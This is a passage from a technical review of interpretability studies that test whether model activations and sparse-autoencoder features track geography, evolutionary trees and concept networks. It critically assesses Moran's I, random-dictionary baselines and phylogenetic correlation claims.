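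Some of the maps follow the borders of the regions in the prompts. For example, the unit with the highest Moran's I in layer 31 had high values in New York State and low ones in Pennsylvania, high values in Northern Ireland and generally low ones in Great Britain, and a patchwork of high and low values across Italy. The SAE's Wales feature is another example.

De Sabbata and colleagues anticipated some similarity within each named region, and argued that clusters at a different scale from the names in the prompts would be evidence of something beyond that similarity. They found several such clusters. The values of one unit in layer 7 rose steadily from the north of Italy to the south, across dozens of provinces. The SAE feature for southern Italy also spans many provinces.

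This answers the simplest form of the objection, since no single word in the prompts marks out southern Italy. However, a feature with high values for the names of a few dozen southern provinces would produce the same map. The model would then treat Lecce, Bari and Cosenza as similar, which is a kind of geographical knowledge, but the evidence for it would come from about 100 province names rather than 9,959 towns. Subtracting each province's average from its towns' values and recomputing Moran's I would show whether any pattern remains within provinces. De Sabbata and colleagues do not report such a test.

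The similarity between provinces may come from the words that tend to appear near their names in text. Barenholtz found that the static word vectors of eastern place names are closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt", while the vectors of western place names are closer to those of American university names.

Another cross-border SAE feature is harder to interpret. It had high values in north-east Italy, especially around Venice, and in north-west England, especially around Liverpool. De Sabbata and colleagues considered whether the two areas might be linked by a shared history as ports and industrial centres, but noted that Genoa has a comparable history and did not have high values. They concluded that the feature probably responds to more than one thing. Moran's I is high for such a feature because each cluster is compact, and it would be just as high if the clusters were unrelated.

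Another feature had high values in large cities, including New York, Philadelphia, London, Manchester and Milan. It is easy to interpret and cannot come from the region names. However, these cities have their size in common, not their position. A feature for city size can still have a high Moran's I if its values are also high in the suburbs.

Spelling could also produce regional patterns. A unit in layer 15 had particularly high values in East Anglia and the East Midlands, neither of which appeared in any prompt. Place names ending in "-by", such as Derby and Corby, are common in the East Midlands because of Viking settlement, so a unit that responds to a group of letters could produce part of that map. Nobody has tested this for Mistral. For probes, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that counts of short letter sequences alone set a high baseline for locating places in New York City, plausibly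 because many of the place names include the name of a borough.

The local maps also need careful reading, because the researchers measured each value against the average for British, Italian and American places combined. If a unit had uniformly high values for Italian names, all of Italy would appear as a cluster, even with no pattern inside the country.

The study therefore supports the claim that many activations vary with geographic location, but it does not rule out simpler explanations or test whether the model uses these patterns. A follow-up, *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues, 2026), describes the evidence from probes and SAEs as preliminary and uses an intervention instead. The team gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, prompts about 249 UK towns and cities. One version placed the town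 "near" an unnamed city, and the others placed it between five and a thousand miles away. The team then copied activations from the "near" prompt into the distance prompts and measured how far the next-word prediction moved towards the one for the "near" prompt.

Replacing the activations at the end of the number, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles", had a strong effect in the early layers. The effect was generally larger for distances of hundreds of miles. Replacing the activations at "miles from" had a weaker, more diffuse effect. The experiment concerns how a model processes stated distances. It does not involve the southern-Italy feature or the other mapped features, which come from a different model.

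### Satellite data and a random dictionary

The place-name study did not compare its features with untrained ones. Benson, Yang and Reichstein made that comparison for satellite data in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026). An Earth embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of land. The team used two collections that have one embedding for every 10-metre pixel. Google's AlphaEarth has 64 numbers per embedding, and Tessera has 128. They trained several kinds of SAE, each with 1,024 features, of which about 16 were active on a typical pixel.

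Their frozen-decoder baseline had the same size and sparsity, but only its encoder, the part that decides which directions are active, learned anything.

To compute Moran's I, the researchers averaged each feature within each of 1,500 square patches of land around the world, each 640 metres across. They counted the eight nearest patches as a patch's neighbours. They also measured each feature's correlation length. For comparison, they included the raw numbers and three standard ways of re-expressing them, including principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance.

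| Measure on AlphaEarth | Raw numbers | Standard decompositions | Frozen-decoder baseline | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Moran's I | 0.65 | 0.27–0.37 | 0.21 | 0.15–0.24 |
| Median correlation length | 1,240 km | 200–270 km | 23 km | 20–33 km |
| Variance explained with 16 components or features | 33% | 68–70% | 78% | 93–97% |

Two more random dictionaries had median Moran's I values of 0.21 and 0.23, compared with 0.22 for the trained SAE of the same type. On Tessera, the trained SAE again scored 0.22, and the three random dictionaries scored between 0.20 and 0.22. Correlation length did not distinguish trained SAEs from random dictionaries either.

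Scale partly explains the low values for both kinds of SAE. If 1,500 patches are spread over the world's land, they are roughly 300 kilometres apart, so this Moran's I measures similarity between places in the same broad region. The typical SAE feature varies over tens of kilometres, so most of the similarity disappears within the distance between neighbouring patches. A lower Moran's I therefore means that more of a feature's spatial structure is at finer scales, not that the feature has less of it.

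The reason the random dictionary does as well lies in the formula. Let eᵢ be the embedding of patch i after subtracting the average embedding, and let a feature's value be its component along a fixed direction d. Moran's I for that feature is then

I(d) = dᵀMd / dᵀCd

with M = (1/W) Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼeᵢeⱼᵀ and C = (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ.

M describes how the embeddings of neighbouring patches vary together, and C how the embeddings vary overall. Both depend only on the embeddings and the map, and the dictionary supplies only the direction d. Neighbouring patches here resemble each other along most directions, so most directions, including random ones, give a positive I.

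An SAE also sets all but the most active features to zero. This cuts a smooth surface into separate areas where the feature is active, which shortens the correlation length and lowers Moran's I. It happens with both random and learned dictionaries, and in both, patches with similar embeddings activate similar features.

Reconstruction does depend on which directions the dictionary contains, because an SAE that rebuilds each embedding from only 16 directions needs directions along which the embeddings vary. On AlphaEarth, the trained SAE left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, and the frozen-decoder baseline left 22%. On Tessera, the figures were 8.4% and 47%. These differences are far larger than the variation between training runs, so the dictionary learned something about the data during training. This doesn't show that it learned geography, because an SAE could reconstruct its input well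 with features that have no spatial pattern.

The features that contribute most to the reconstruction are regional. In one trained SAE, six features accounted for 40% of the total squared activation. These six included close matches for most of the leading principal components, which vary mainly between distant parts of the world. Benson and colleagues offer a plausible reason. In AlphaEarth, 91% of the variance lies between patches rather than within them, so an SAE trained to reconstruct the data will favour directions that separate regions. It may therefore split a concept that occurs on several continents into several features, each covering one region.

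### Features that look like rainforests and deserts

In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) scored features directly on geographical compactness. They trained SAEs on three location encoders, which turn a latitude and longitude into an embedding. The highest-scoring features included ones for the Amazon rainforest, Australian deserts and archaeological sites in the Middle East. A few of the others responded to faults in the satellite images around Greenland, which also form a compact area on a map.

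Their geographic monosemanticity score asks whether the places where a feature is strongly active are close together. In the form that Benson and colleagues took from the released code, it is

GeoMS = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ

where the sums run over all pairs of places, aᵢ is the feature's activation at place i on a scale from 0 to 1, and sᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ/500 km) falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance dᵢⱼ grows. The score is thus an average closeness, with more weight on pairs where the feature is strongly active.

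Some compactness is almost inevitable in a location encoder's features. The encoder's input is the position itself, so any feature that changes gradually with the input will have similar values at nearby places. The score also depends on which places are sampled. Betti and colleagues found higher geographic scores for places that people had photographed than for places drawn at random from all land. Photographs cluster around cities and tourist sites, so even a feature with the same value everywhere would probably score higher on the photographed places.

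Benson and colleagues applied the score to their own SAEs and included both missing comparisons. On AlphaEarth, a feature with the same value everywhere would score 0.008. The frozen-decoder baseline, which has a random dictionary, averaged 0.102, and the trained SAEs averaged between 0.125 and 0.140. Training therefore made a difference that Moran's I had not shown, but the baseline already achieved 69 to 81% of the trained SAEs' rise above the uniform score. On Tessera, it achieved 50 to 63%.

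A feature may match a real climate zone for reasons other than climate. Benson and colleagues examined three features that were active mainly on trees and shrubs, and looked up the climate of the 2,000 patches where each feature was most active. For one feature, 80% of these patches lay in tropical rainforest climate. For another, 91% lay in subarctic and other cold continental climates. For the third, the largest group, 39%, lay in hot semi-arid climate. These matches do not by themselves show that the SAE discovered types of vegetation without labels.

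In a stricter test, the researchers took every patch with at least half its area under trees and assigned it to whichever of up to six features was most active there, which divided the world's forest into groups. They compared these groups with maps of biomes and natural vegetation, and did the same for 50 random divisions of the same forest into compact areas of the same sizes. The random divisions matched the maps about as well (p = 0.31 for biomes and 0.14 for natural vegetation, after correcting for choosing the best match). Climate and vegetation change gradually across the globe, so nearly any compact piece of forest falls mostly within one zone.

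The frozen-decoder baseline, whose dictionary is random, also had features that matched these climates. Its best features placed 98 to 99% of their top patches in the matching climates, compared with 93 to 96% for the best trained features. However, the trained features covered more of each zone. The baseline's feature for dry savanna was confined to the Sahel, while the trained one also appeared in southern Africa, South America and Australia. The trained features also varied within a patch, whereas the baseline's were high on almost every pixel of their top patches. These differences suggest that training improved the features, but they come from inspecting maps, and Benson and colleagues do not claim that the SAE recovered a classification of biomes.

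The southern-Italy feature has the same weakness, because its name comes from recognising a familiar region in a compact cluster. A fair test would measure how often a random compact piece of Italy matches some named region as well as this cluster does.

### Maps of the network's own units

Some papers report Moran's I for neural networks without testing any knowledge of places. Neighbouring cells in the brain often respond to similar things, and researchers have built networks that imitate this by arranging the units on a grid and rewarding similarity between neighbours during training. Moran's I measures how similar neighbouring units are on that grid, so a high value shows that this training worked.

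In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) arranged each set of 784 units in a language model on a 28-by-28 grid. Their map of how differently each unit responded to verbs and nouns had a Moran's I of 0.48, compared with 0.11 for a model trained without the topographic constraint. In *Topographic constraints shape brain-like component structure in auditory models*, Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues (2025) report a smoothness score that rose from −0.002 to 0.62 as they strengthened their constraint, with little change in accuracy.

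Training neighbouring units to be similar does not always produce positive spatial autocorrelation. *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity* (Truong and Hasson, 2025) compares two constraints in small image classifiers with units arranged on an 11-by-11 grid. Training neighbours to have similar incoming weights gave a positive Moran's I. Training them to have similar activations gave a negative Moran's I, because the networks satisfied the constraint by making some pairs of units nearly identical while the other units stayed dissimilar.

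Rathi and colleagues blurred the language model's activations to imitate the coarse resolution of a brain scanner, mixing each unit's value with those of its neighbours. Moran's I rose from 0.48 to 0.81 in the model with the constraint, and from 0.11 to 0.60 in the model without it. This also matters for maps of the world, because any step that averages neighbouring values before the test can create much of the pattern it detects.

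## Do model representations follow family trees?

The best-known evidence that a model's activations follow a family tree comes from Evo 2, which was trained to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) describes how the institute, the chip maker NVIDIA and several partners built the model and trained it on genomes from all domains of life. One partner, the interpretability company Goodfire, reported in 2025 that it had found the tree of life in the model's activations. Goodfire's later overview, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, says "the entire tree of life lies on a complex manifold", but the analysis covered only bacteria. A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface inside a larger space, which here is the space of all possible activations.

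### From genomes to distances

Two participants in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, repeated the analysis in October 2025. Their write-up, *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), also describes Goodfire's method. Goodfire took more than 2,400 species from the Genome Taxonomy Database, a catalogue of microbes that comes with an evolutionary tree. It ran stretches of 4,000 DNA letters, covering about 5% of each genome, through Evo 2 and recorded the activations in layer 24 of 32. It averaged the activations over the last 2,000 letters of each stretch, where the model had enough context, and then averaged across stretches to get one vector of 4,096 numbers for each species.

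The distance between two species on the tree is the total length of the branches connecting them. Goodfire first compared this with cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors, and found a rank correlation of 0.80. It then linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours by angle and measured the shortest path through these links between every two species. The length of these paths had an ordinary correlation of 0.78 with tree distance. A curved relation between two distances does not lower their rank correlation as long as one rises whenever the other does, so measuring along paths seems to have made the relation more linear rather than much stronger.

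Finally, Goodfire fitted ten weighted combinations of the 4,096 numbers so that the angles between the resulting ten-number vectors would match the tree distances. This is a probe with the tree as its target, and it reached a correlation of 0.98. Goodfire tested it on clades left out of the fitting, which made up about 20% of the species. A clade is a complete branch of the tree, so this test is much stricter than leaving out species at random, where most test species would still have close relatives in the training data.

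Goodfire chose layer 24 because probes for taxonomic groups worked best there. That choice favours a high correlation, but it is very unlikely to produce one as high as 0.98 by itself.

### A weaker reproduction

The ARENA team had four and a half days and one graphics processor. They used 2,458 bacterial species and followed the same steps.

| Distance compared with the tree | Goodfire | Reproduction |
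|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest path through neighbours | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Fitted ten-dimensional projection | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The team concluded that they had reproduced the finding, but more weakly, and suspected that their data was the reason. Their species came from three files of Evo 2's training data and made up about 2.3% of the tree. Goodfire may have picked species that covered the tree more evenly. Uneven coverage would also harm the neighbour graph, because a species with few relatives in the sample still gets 27 links, some of them to distant species. An earlier run with fewer species had produced a somewhat cleaner plot. Goodfire also did not state several of its choices, including which species it used and how it trained the projection.

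The team also pointed to a difference in validation, but this makes the gap harder to explain. They fitted their projection to all 2,458 species and measured the correlation on the same species, which should give a higher figure than a test on new clades. With 4,096 numbers per species and only 2,458 species, a weighted sum can generally reproduce any set of target values exactly, even those from a shuffled tree. The 0.504 therefore probably reflects the fitting procedure more than what Evo 2 represents. Only a test on held-out species, such as Goodfire's, is informative here.

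The 2,458 species form 3,019,653 pairs, but these pairs are not independent data points. Each species appears in 2,457 of them, so one unusual vector shifts thousands of distances at once, and the species are themselves related. Treating the pairs as independent would make the standard error of a correlation near zero too small, at about 0.0006, and would put even the weak correlation of 0.105 some 180 standard errors from zero.

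A high correlation over all pairs can also come from coarse structure. Suppose the bacteria fell into 20 equal classes, with tree distances averaging 1 within a class and 2.25 between classes, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 5% of the pairs would lie within a class. If the vectors encoded only each species' class, giving every pair one of two distances, the correlation with the tree would still be about 0.67. Goodfire's 0.78 is not far above that, but its 0.98 would require much finer information than class alone.

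### Similar DNA without a tree

Even a correlation of 0.98 does not show that Evo 2 represents a family tree, because related bacteria have similar DNA. A model that gives similar activations to similar DNA will place relatives together even if it does not represent their ancestry.

An example without any model makes this clear. Suppose evolution consists only of single letters changing at random, each equally likely to become any of the other three. If two genomes are separated by an average of d changes per position, the share of positions at which they differ is

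p = ¾(1 − e^(−4d/3)).

The share of mismatched positions, p, is about 9% at an evolutionary distance of d = 0.1, 55% at d = 1 and 70% at d = 2. Counting mismatches therefore ranks pairs of sequences by evolutionary distance, although a list of letters contains no tree. The relation is curved because new changes fall on positions that have already changed, so p levels off at 75%. Adding up short steps between close relatives would partly straighten the curve, as the neighbour graph did for Evo 2. A curved surface is therefore not evidence of anything beyond similarity.

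The small number of dimensions is also weak evidence. Even a random projection to ten dimensions typically changes each distance by only about a fifth after rescaling, and a projection fitted to the tree can preserve them more closely.

Goodfire tried to separate ancestry from sequence similarity by averaging activations over many stretches from different parts of each genome. The stretches were not aligned gene by gene between species, so letter-by-letter similarity cannot explain why the vectors match the family tree. But averaging preserves traits of the whole genome. Bacteria differ greatly in their share of the letters G and C, in how often they use each short sequence of letters, and in which of several equivalent three-letter codes they use for an amino acid. Close relatives tend to be alike in all of these. Averaging may even make these traits more prominent, because details specific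 to single genes cancel out.

Evo 2 may also have learned the classification more directly, from labels in its training data. The ARENA team found that part of this data has a tag every 131,000 letters naming the organism's domain, phylum and lower groups. The team wanted to keep these tags out of the test input because they would have given away the answer, but training on them could already have taught the model to associate DNA with named groups.

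The compact, detectable surface is weak evidence for Goodfire's interpretation that the model uses it. A model that used ancestry would need to represent it somehow, but similar DNA would produce the surface whether or not the model used it. An intervention would be more convincing. In the same overview, Goodfire describes one on a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley. The model's vectors for the car's position lay along a curve, and moving the activations along that curve moved the car smoothly in the predicted image. The equivalent test for Evo 2 would be to move a bacterium's activations towards those of a relative and check whether the predicted DNA became more like the relative's.

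### What other DNA models add

Other studies have found similar groupings, with the same ambiguity. *GENERator* (2025) reports that a DNA model's vectors for segments from six groups of plants, animals and other complex organisms formed clearly separate clusters. The segments came from random positions, so the clusters do not depend on matching genes. The clusters separated better when the segments grew from 16,000 to 96,000 letters, but longer segments also sample a genome's composition more accurately.

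The evidence on individual features comes from a small test in *Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* (CAIRN Institute, 2026). The test ran 1,500 pieces of DNA from three plants and two mammals through Evo 2 and an SAE with 32,768 features, at most 64 of them active for any piece. A classifier then used the feature values to tell two species apart, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Every plant–animal pair scored 1.000, two broad-leaved plants scored 0.906, and human and mouse scored 0.774. The scores fall as the species become more closely related, but five species give very few independent comparisons, and differences in DNA composition could produce the same order.

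In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) tested how much composition explains. They counted how often each of the 4,096 possible six-letter sequences occurs in a piece of DNA and used the frequencies as a baseline on 57 classification tasks, such as recognising the start of a gene. The baseline beat the vectors of a smaller version of Evo 2 on 52 of the tasks. But composition did not account for most of what that model computed. From the same frequencies, a linear model could predict only 17% of the variation in a typical component of its vectors, compared with 75% for another DNA model, HyenaDNA.

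These results do not settle the question about bacteria. Civale and colleagues used vectors for single sequences, in which local detail matters, while Goodfire averaged over many stretches of each genome. Composition could account for much more of those averages than of single-sequence vectors. A direct comparison would give each bacterium a vector of six-letter frequencies, fit the ten-dimensional projection to those vectors, and test it on the same held-out clades. If this projection also scored close to 0.98, composition would be enough to explain the Evo 2 result.

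Civale and colleagues also describe a shuffle that rearranges a sequence while keeping the count of every six-letter string the same. If Evo 2's vectors for shuffled genomes still matched the tree, the match would not depend on the order of those strings. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) used a simpler replacement on HyenaDNA. The model's score for a regulatory element was 0.63 with the standard sequence and 0.62 with a random sequence that had the same share of A and T. It fell to 0.54 when that share dropped from 89% to 56%.

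### Rebuilding the tree

A correlation between distances can be high even when close relatives are in the wrong order. A more demanding test is to build a tree from the model's vectors and compare its branches with those of the accepted tree. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to eight models. Seven were protein language models, which learn to predict amino acids, and the eighth was Evo 2. The researchers measured the distance between the vectors of each pair of proteins, then built a tree from those distances using neighbour joining, a standard algorithm.

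They scored each tree with the normalised Robinson–Foulds distance. Every internal branch of a tree divides its members into two sets, and the score is the share of these divisions that appear in only one of the two trees. It is 0 when the trees branch identically and 1 when they share none of these divisions. The measure is severe, since moving one species from one end of a ladder-shaped tree of ten species to the other raises the score from 0 to 1.

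The baseline was Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ. Ektefaie and colleagues also trained a small model, Phyla, to reproduce evolutionary groupings. The test used 1,533 trees from the TreeBase collection and 9,586 from the TreeFam collection. Lower scores are better.

| Method | TreeBase | TreeFam |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and standard tree-building software | 0.65 | 0.32 |
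| Phyla | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Hamming distance | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Six of the protein models | 0.77–0.81 | 0.67–0.73 |
| ProGen2-XLarge, the largest protein model | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Evo 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

All eight models did worse on TreeBase than Hamming distance, which simply counts mismatches, but six of them did better than it on TreeFam. The general statement by Ektefaie and colleagues that existing models fail to beat Hamming distance therefore holds only for TreeBase. Evo 2 did worse than the baseline on both collections. Its score of 0.84 means that only about a sixth of its tree's divisions were correct.

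This result does not necessarily conflict with Goodfire's 0.98. Goodfire averaged over many parts of each genome and fitted a projection that removed everything unrelated to the tree, whereas this test used whole vectors for single proteins. Averaging reduces noise in a signal of ancestry, whatever its source. But the contrast fits the explanation from composition, since one gene gives much less information about a genome's overall composition than dozens of stretches do.

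Training Phyla on the relations between sequences clearly improved its scores. When Ektefaie and colleagues trained the same architecture to predict hidden amino acids instead, its scores worsened to 0.83 and 0.79. However, they measured the training distances by mismatches between aligned sequences, because distances from actual trees had not significantly improved the results. Phyla therefore learned to estimate sequence similarity without an alignment, which was enough to rebuild trees better than the other models did.

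### Birds that look alike

Unlike these studies, Sun (2026), in *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning*, used one of biologists' own measures of phylogenetic signal, Blomberg's K, and applied it to a network that identifies birds in photographs. Sun trained the network on a collection of 4.8 million images of 10,922 species, after removing duplicates and errors. The training labels were species names only, not families or orders. The network's final layer has 512 weights for each species, which determine how strongly an image counts as that species, and Sun used these weights as the species' vector.

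For the 198 species on a recent evolutionary tree, a version of K for many measurements was 0.415, well below the 1 expected from drift along the tree. The largest value in 999 shuffles of the species was 0.363, giving a p-value of 0.001. The vectors therefore follow the tree to some extent, but K was not far above the largest shuffled value. Comparing K with 0 instead would overstate how closely the vectors follow the tree.

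Sun also searched for the direction with the strongest phylogenetic signal and found a K of 2.08, which Sun interpreted to mean that close relatives were twice as similar along it as expected under drift. Searching for the strongest direction inflates K, especially with as many dimensions as species (198 of each). When the species were shuffled to remove any real signal, the same search still produced a K of up to 1.33. The result is still significant, but "twice as similar" is not a fair description of its size. K also cannot identify the evolutionary process behind a pattern.

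The network's mistakes show more clearly what its vectors represent. When Sun grouped all species by the similarity of their vectors, tinamous were placed among pheasants, quails and their relatives. Tinamous are related to ostriches and other large flightless birds, but they are compact and live on the ground, as quails do. Swallows were placed near swifts, which resemble them but belong to another order. The simplest explanation is that the vectors reflect appearance, which usually follows ancestry except where distantly related birds have evolved similar bodies.

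Appearance doesn't explain every cluster either. Many extinct species formed a group of their own, possibly because their pictures showed skeletons or were artists' reconstructions. Sun removed these species from the later analyses, but the example shows how the type of image can create a cluster unrelated to evolution.

### Language families

Languages have family trees too, and text models can represent a whole language as a vector in several ways. *Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference* (2026) lists several studies that found signs of ancestry in such vectors, including one by Bjerva and colleagues (2019). They trained a model on texts translated into English from various languages, and it learned a vector for each original language from the faint traces left in the translations. Related languages had similar vectors, but of the several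 kinds of similarity they compared, similarity of grammatical structure matched the vectors most closely. They concluded that ancestry was probably a confounder, since related languages tend to have similar grammar.

Rama and colleagues reached a different result in 2020. They gave a multilingual version of the language model BERT words for the same basic concepts in 100 languages and compared the resulting vectors. Distance on the family tree was the strongest predictor of the distance between vectors. The results may differ because the studies used different materials. English translations preserve little of the original vocabulary, leaving mostly grammar to detect. Word lists contain many words that related languages inherited from a common ancestor, such as German "Wasser" and English "water", and a model can detect those from spelling.

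In *Similarity All The Way Up*, Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026) used running text instead of word lists. They gave 12 older language models 7,500 sentences in each of 38 Indo-European languages and estimated the distribution of activations for each language. They then measured how much the distributions differed between every two languages and built a tree from these differences. They compared this tree with a published one based on which basic words the languages share by descent.

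The trees from the models largely recovered the main branches of the family. The tree from XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on 100 languages, separated the Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages. But it placed the two Baltic languages in the middle of the Slavic ones and paired Greek with Welsh. The pairing of Greek with Welsh appeared in several models' trees, and Rakshit and colleagues could not explain it.

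Writing systems account for some of the structure. Slavic languages written in Cyrillic formed a separate cluster from those written in the Latin alphabet. Script cannot explain the whole result, though, because Hindi and Urdu stayed in the same group despite their different scripts, and Persian was placed beside languages of northern India, not with Arabic. Shared vocabulary might explain more of it, particularly since the reference tree is itself based on vocabulary. Rakshit and colleagues treat the way a model divides text into word pieces as part of the model, not as a confounder, and they do not compare the model's tree with one built from shared word pieces alone. In the two models for which they had training snapshots, the match with the reference tree began to appear within 100 training steps, early enough to suggest that fairly simple properties of the text are sufficient to start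 it.

The researchers also weren't trying to recover strict ancestry. Norwegian and Icelandic both descend from Old West Norse, and Danish from Old East Norse, but contact has made Norwegian much more similar to Danish. A model that placed Norwegian next to Danish would match how the languages are written today but not their ancestry.

Rakshit and colleagues also tested whether models that match the reference tree more closely perform better. Across eight models, the match between the distances in the two trees had a rank correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test (p = 0.02). A stricter measure that required identical subgroups had a correlation of only 0.38 (p = 0.35). The models were trained on different amounts of multilingual text, and in the two direct comparisons the multilingual versions matched the reference tree better than the mainly English ones. More multilingual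 training could improve both the match and the accuracy, even if the models made no use of the similarity between languages.

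## Do features form networks of related concepts?

Maps and family trees exist independently of the model, but there is rarely a ready-made network of concepts to compare with. Researchers therefore usually build one from the model's own features and then look for groups in it. The features are the nodes of this network, whereas in the analyses of towns and bacteria each feature gave a value for every town or bacterium.

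### Three ways to draw a link

The simplest rule links two SAE features if both are non-zero on the same piece of text. Another links features whose directions in the dictionary are similar, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. A third, called conditional dependence, links two features only if one still helps to predict the other after the analyst accounts for all the remaining features.

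Suppose four features stand for winter, snow, skiing and summer, and a researcher records which of them fire in each of 100 passages. Winter fires in 50 passages. Snow fires in 80% of those and 20% of the others, whether or not skiing fires. Skiing fires at the same rates, so snow and skiing are related only through winter. Summer fires in half the passages, whichever of the other three features fire. Suppose also that winter and summer have similar directions, and that snow and skiing do too.

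| Pair | Correlation of firing | Same, allowing for the other features | Cosine of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter–snow | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Winter–skiing | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Snow–skiing | 0.36 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Winter–summer | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Summer–snow, summer–skiing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every value above 0.3 counts as a link, features that fire together form a triangle of winter, snow and skiing. Conditional dependence gives a chain with winter in the middle. The directions give two separate pairs, neither of which is linked in the chain.

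"Firing together" can also be measured in different ways. Two unrelated features that each fire in 1% of passages agree in 98% of them, because both are nearly always zero. A measure that counts shared zeros as agreement would therefore link almost all features, whereas the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between the two features' firing, is 0 for this pair. The result also depends on passage length, because two concepts that never share a sentence may share every chapter. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, built separate networks for sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper on borrowing methods from the study of brain networks, argues that researchers must declare their nodes, links and null model, because otherwise claims about modularity and similar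 properties "mainly report preprocessing choices".

### Clusters in the wiring

Earlier work avoided most of these choices by using the connections learned in training. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated the units of image classifiers as nodes and the absolute strengths of their connections as link weights. They used an algorithm to divide each network into clusters, usually 12, and scored the division by adding up the share of each cluster's link weight that leads out of it. A low score means well-separated clusters.

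A clustering algorithm finds clusters even in a random network, so Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, ran the same algorithm on the shuffled versions and compared the scores. Shuffling keeps the connection strengths but changes their arrangement.

The trained networks were often more clustered than their shuffled versions, though not by much. In one experiment, the team trained ten networks on handwritten digits, switching off random units during training (dropout) and later removing 90% of the connections. When divided into seven clusters, every network was more clustered than all 320 of its shuffled versions. On average, about 60% of a cluster's link weight went to other clusters, compared with 67% after shuffling.

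The result also depended on the number of clusters and the training data. With two clusters instead of seven, none of the digit networks was significantly clustered. Most networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were no more clustered than shuffled versions of themselves, but six large networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection were. A forerunner of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), added a stricter shuffle that moved only the non-zero weights and so kept the pattern of surviving connections. For digit networks trained without dropout, that pattern was on average less clustered than a random one, so any clustering had to come from the placement of the strong weights.

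Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested this with images of two digits side by side. Networks that had to add two unrelated digits were more clustered, relative to shuffled versions of themselves, than networks that saw two digits of the same class. This supports their explanation, but we cannot tell from connection strengths what the units in a cluster represent.

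Later researchers mostly studied which units are active rather than the connections between units, and language models rather than image classifiers. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) analysed networks of units that are active together, and *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) looked for communities among larger components. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) measured small-world structure, a combination of dense local clusters and short paths between distant nodes, against random networks in which each node had the same number of links as in the original network.

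Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, applied similar measures to sparse features. They extracted 16,384 features per layer from two small Gemma 3 models and linked features that fired together in a million word pieces of text. Both models had communities, highly connected hubs and small-world structure at levels close to those of the brain's cortex. Part of this similarity may come from the method, because networks built from correlations tend to be clustered. If features A and C each have a correlation of 0.9 with feature B, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62.

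### Features that fire together have similar directions

The best-known study of feature networks, *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), compares two of the link rules. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, through the model and counted two features as firing together if both fired within the same block of 256 word pieces. They grouped features that often fired together into clusters, which they called lobes, without using the features' directions.

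When Li and colleagues divided the features into two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three lobes, the English lobe split into one for short texts and dialogue and another for scientific papers. They tested in two ways whether such lobes match the features' directions.

For the first test, they clustered the features again, this time by the cosine similarity of their directions. They measured the agreement between the two sets of clusters with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical clusters. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the average after they shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters.

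For the second test, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction and scored it on the 20% of features they had held back. As a null model, they replaced every direction with a random one and retrained the classifier. The real directions scored 74 standard deviations higher. The figure from the first test was not based on a comparison with random directions.

These numbers show that the match is not due to chance, but they do not measure its strength. With 16,384 features, shuffled labels almost never agree more than slightly, so even weak agreement is many standard deviations above the shuffled average. If both methods produced two equal clusters, an adjusted mutual information of about 0.06 would reach 954 standard deviations. With ten equal clusters, it would take about 0.16. The shuffle also treats every feature as independent, although SAEs often split one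 concept into several near-duplicates that fire together and have similar directions.

Both tests reject the hypothesis that a feature's direction is unrelated to which other features it fires with. But some relation is built into an SAE. A feature generally fires when the activations have a large component along its direction, so two features with similar directions tend to fire on the same inputs, whatever they represent. Li and colleagues replaced the directions only after recording which features fired, so their randomized baseline lacks this built-in relation. A frozen-decoder baseline would keep it, because its features would fire according to their random directions. Li and colleagues write that they "have not explained *why* this structure forms".

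### Correlated data can arrange the directions

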